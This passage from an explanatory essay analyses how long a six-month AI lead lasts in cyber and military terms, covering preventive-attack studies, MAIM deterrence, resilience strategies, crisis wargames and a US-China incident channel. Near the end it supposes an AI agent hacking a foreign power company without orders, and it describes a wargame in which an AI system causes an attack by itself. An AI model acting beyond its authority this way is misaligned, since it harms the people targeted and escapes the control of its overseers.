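A later estimate is similar to AISI's. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3 where the closed models stood six to seven months earlier. The gap in general ability is about as long, since CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model OpenAI had released in December 2025. All these figures compare models that testers could use. Companies sometimes keep a model to themselves for a while, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so a government with access to one might be further ahead than the public comparisons suggest.

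A six-month lead also gives a larger advantage than it used to. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model six months ahead can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long. At the seven-month doubling time METR estimated in early 2025, the tasks would have been only 1.8 times as long. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so these figures are only a loose guide to hacking ability.

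### Ahead of a rival's models or ahead of its defenses

A military advantage gained with AI can outlast the lead in models that produced it. Suppose an American model finds a flaw in a Chinese military logistics system on January 1, and China has an equally good model by July 1. China's technicians still have to find the flaw and fix it. If finding it takes a month and fixing it takes 43 days, the median in Verizon's data, the United States can exploit the flaw until mid-September, two and a half months after its lead in models ended. If the flaw is instead in a radar that nobody updates, it may last for years.

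From July, China can search American systems just as well. A government that worries about retaliation in kind might therefore want to act before July, even though its own exploit would still work in August.

The lead over defenses can also end first. Microsoft can't easily fix Windows for American customers without also fixing it for Chinese customers, so early-access programs such as Project Glasswing also protect some of the systems that American hackers might want to enter. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, but defenders don't seem to have finished. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures in late October, known as "Black October", that strained the specialists who respond to break-ins. He expects the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level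 off.

A follower can also be dangerous without catching up completely. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that freely available models are already extremely useful for several kinds of hacking. Against a target with old, unpatched software, the second-best model may do as well as the best. The best model's extra ability should matter more against an alert opponent, but the tests can't measure how much, because the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for triggering an alarm.

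### What a six-month lead is worth to each side

The leader may want to use a brief advantage while it has one, and it has a much better reason to spy than to strike first. In the earlier payoff test, a modest advantage that was certain to vanish justified a first strike only if war was already very likely. Hackers who enter a network in June with the help of a superior model, however, may still be there a year later, long after the rival's models have caught up.

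A short lead gives the follower a reason to wait. Suppose the follower loses 2 units for each month it is behind, and would lose 100 units in the war that would follow an attack on the leader's AI industry. It would lose only 12 units during a six-month lead, so it should wait. Attacking would make sense only if the lead would otherwise last more than 50 months and the attack succeeded. But if the leader could do so much damage in six months that the follower expected to lose 150 units, even a short lead would be worth fighting over.

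*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines this choice for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Burdette and Demelash ask how large and sudden a shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the RAND study's finding that the odds of attack are highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The odds rise further if leaders also expect rapid change and "durable first-mover advantages." If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has more reason to think it can catch up.

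*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, in the version RAND published, considers three scenarios and puts the probability of war low in absolute terms. It finds an attack more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent a rival from gaining one. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know its own capabilities and might have new ways to attack with little loss, whereas a state trying to stop a monopoly would be guessing about a rival's secret project. This finding counts against taking comfort in short leads. A leader that expects to be overtaken in six months has less to lose by waiting if it could catch up again, but one that values its monopoly extremely highly has six months in which to protect it.

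The game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) has more reassuring implications. Two countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate and take less care. The first to develop it receives A, and the other receives B, its share of the benefits once the technology spreads. The countries tend to accelerate when the first-mover advantage outweighs the perceived risks, and cooperation becomes more stable when the risks are greater. The game doesn't include an attack. But if a country can copy its rival's AI within months, its B should be not far below A, so it has less reason to accelerate.

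### Fearon on nuclear weapons and Mueller on what leaders believe

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays with a range of views, commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect no large gap between the dates when the major powers reach each milestone. They add that a government with a temporary lead wouldn't know how big the lead was or how long it would last, which should make the government less willing to gamble on it.

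The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a large lead would let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and the United States, despite its vastly stronger forces, has not persuaded it to give them up. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one.

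To escape this, a state with AGI would need either a nearly perfect missile defense or a disarming first strike, and Fearon thinks neither is likely. He doubts a first strike for largely the same reasons as Acton and other skeptics: nobody could rehearse it, the target could adapt, and the effects of hacking would probably be temporary.

North Korea is good evidence about invasion but weaker evidence about a fight over territory that neither side considers vital. Fearon concedes that a state might gain a great deal in conventional operations, "at least in the short run," if it could disable an opponent's military networks and remove every intruder from its own. A brief AI lead would be most tempting to use in such operations, for example in a war over Taiwan. New weapons take time to design, build and practice with, and the lead might disappear before they reached the troops. A government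 could use a lead in hacking almost immediately, because hacking needs no new factories.

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, writes in the same volume that what leaders believe about AGI matters more than how close it really is. The race would cause a war only if it gave leaders a new motive and deterrence failed. A desperate enough country may attack despite poor odds, as Japan did in 1941. But Mueller notes that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive early work and then copy the results. China would then have more reason to spy on the data centers than to strike them with missiles, since a strike would destroy what it hoped to copy.

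In 2025 Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumed that governments would then need more than a few years to put it to wide use. The speed of progress since then makes that timeline look less certain. But his argument about belief doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and it leads him to advise whoever is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential. He admits that the US government has little control over this, because companies have a strong incentive to oversell it to investors.

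### How a brief lead might become a lasting one

A leader could make a six-month lead last by sabotaging its rival's data centers, or by using its AI to speed up its own AI research until nobody could catch up.

When AI speeds up research, it can widen the leading country's advantage in ability without lengthening its lead in time. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart, and AI speeds up each country's research by the same amount when it reaches a given point. The follower still reaches every point six months after the leader. But if ability doubles every 3.6 months, the leader is about three times as capable, and if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. A government facing a rival 64 times as capable would be right to worry about what might happen before it caught up.

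The gap in time grows only if the follower moves more slowly than the leader, perhaps because it has fewer chips, and it shrinks if the follower can steal or copy the leader's methods. The gap that AISI measured shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, so those figures are no evidence that the leaders were increasing their lead. However, the figures would be of little use for judging a model that a company was using secretly for its own research.

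Sabotage has a different weakness, in that a digital attack on a data center delays a project for only weeks or months. Afterward, the victim searches its networks and removes the attacker's access. To keep a rival behind for ten years, the leader would have to succeed repeatedly against a victim that knew what was happening. Bombing would do more lasting damage but risk war with a nuclear power. A brief lead may therefore be hard to extend by force unless it comes with a much larger military advantage, of the kind Fearon doubts.

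### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the fear of being left behind could keep the peace. The great powers would not let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They would sabotage the project first, by corrupting the model's training or, if necessary, damaging data centers. Each state would expect this and hold back. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To keep the situation stable, it recommends that states agree on how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

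IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the case for such sabotage into premises. One is that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. IAPS argues that this depends on the gap in ability, since reaching some threshold a week earlier would not give a country supremacy. If Chinese models stay nearly as good as American ones, the premise fails and China has little reason to attack. At today's pace of progress, the half-year gap of 2026 is small enough to support that conclusion, but it might not be if progress became much faster.

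*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) responded to MAIM within days, and Mazarr returns to the objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This argument is strong against a plan to destroy a whole industry, but weaker against sabotage of a single training run, which might need access to only one company.

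His objection about timing is harder to answer. AI improves in many small steps, and it is not obvious when a rival's project becomes intolerable. A state that attacks early starts a war over something that may never have worked, but if it waits, the rival's new AI may be able to block the attack. Each side would therefore study the other's laboratories for signs that time was running out, producing what Rehman and colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

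MAIM would also rely partly on short-lived digital weapons. As AI helps companies find flaws in their own systems, a government could be losing its means of sabotaging a rival's training run just as the rival's project became more threatening. It would then be under pressure to act both before it lost access and before the project advanced further. It also couldn't prove that it had access without helping the rival remove it, the same problem that makes other secret digital weapons poor deterrents.

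Mazarr adds that the comparison with the Cold War is backward. The threat of mutual destruction kept the peace because neither side could stop the other from retaliating, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, peace depends on both sides staying ready to strike first.

### Building AI industries that can survive an attack

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making an attack pointless. It calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy aims to get the country through the transition without a disaster, whoever reaches AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

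Resilience could mean spreading the work over several well-protected data centers, keeping spare capacity and making sure no single site is essential. If a rival could delay American AI by only a week, it would gain little by attacking, and a short-lived way into one data center would hardly be worth using. Resilience is also less threatening than a bigger missile force, because a reinforced data center can't be used to attack anyone.

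Resilience is expensive, though, and the costs come before the benefits. Mueller points out that an opponent can attack whatever remains unprotected, and that private companies may resist measures that slow them down. A rival that expects to lose its access might also use it before the work is finished. And a country can't fully pursue both resilience and MAIM, the strategy Hendrycks et al. favor, because under MAIM some vulnerability reassures a rival that it could still stop a dangerous project.

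Mazarr recommends formal American and Chinese pledges not to attack each other's AI projects, along with better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. The pledges wouldn't bind a frightened government, but in calmer times they might make officials on each side less likely to mistake an ordinary intrusion for the start of a campaign to destroy their AI industry.

### What people playing officials did in exercises

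Predd, Chessen and Smith ran a crisis scenario called Two Moonshots six times (*Infinite Potential*, 2025). Participants advised an imaginary American president after intelligence agencies reported that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company announced that it had reached what it considered AGI and asked for government support.

Participants' recommendations depended heavily on what they thought AGI would do. Those who thought it would give a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, quick enough that the government would have had to bypass its normal procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that could make a crisis with China less stable. Participants more worried about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Many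 participants wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last.

This agrees with Burdette and Demelash, but it isn't independent proof that belief in a lasting lead makes people aggressive. Predd and colleagues did not tell some groups that the lead would last six months and others that it would last decades, so hawkish participants may instead have been readier to believe in a large advantage. The scenario also placed every participant on the American side, so it doesn't show how Chinese officials would have reacted to the participants' choices.

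*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which the American government faces an attack caused by AI. The main need was to work out who or what was responsible. A government that wrongly blames a rival for something an AI system did by itself could start the war it was trying to avoid.

### What the US-China channel could do

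In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported. The channel would be most useful in a case like the one in Robot Insurgency. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company without orders, Washington could tell Beijing which company was responsible, explain how to recognize the agent's activity and help shut it down. Without that message, Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for preparation for war and attack early.

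A government preparing for war could send the same message, so an explanation is much more credible if it includes technical evidence that the other side can check. The two states would have to decide in advance what to share, because the evidence might reveal something about their own models or networks. Each would also have to answer when the other called. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

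Such a channel could make each government think that war, or a first strike by the rival, was less likely, though it would not keep an exploit working or stop a rival from catching up. In the payoff test, those beliefs mattered more than how fast an advantage decayed, so even a modest effect on them could be valuable.

The slower dialogue could deal with what each side believes about the lead. Kreps argues that the dangerous period is when rivals can't tell what the other has, and that more openness would help. Governments won't reveal their best secret models, and evidence of a large lead could frighten the follower. But British and American testers already publish how far Chinese models trail in hacking, and officials in Beijing can read that the gap was a matter of months. The two governments could compare such measurements regularly, starting with dangers neither wants, such as terrorists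 using AI to make biological weapons. Limits on military hacking would be much harder to agree on, because each government may hope to hold the next six-month lead.
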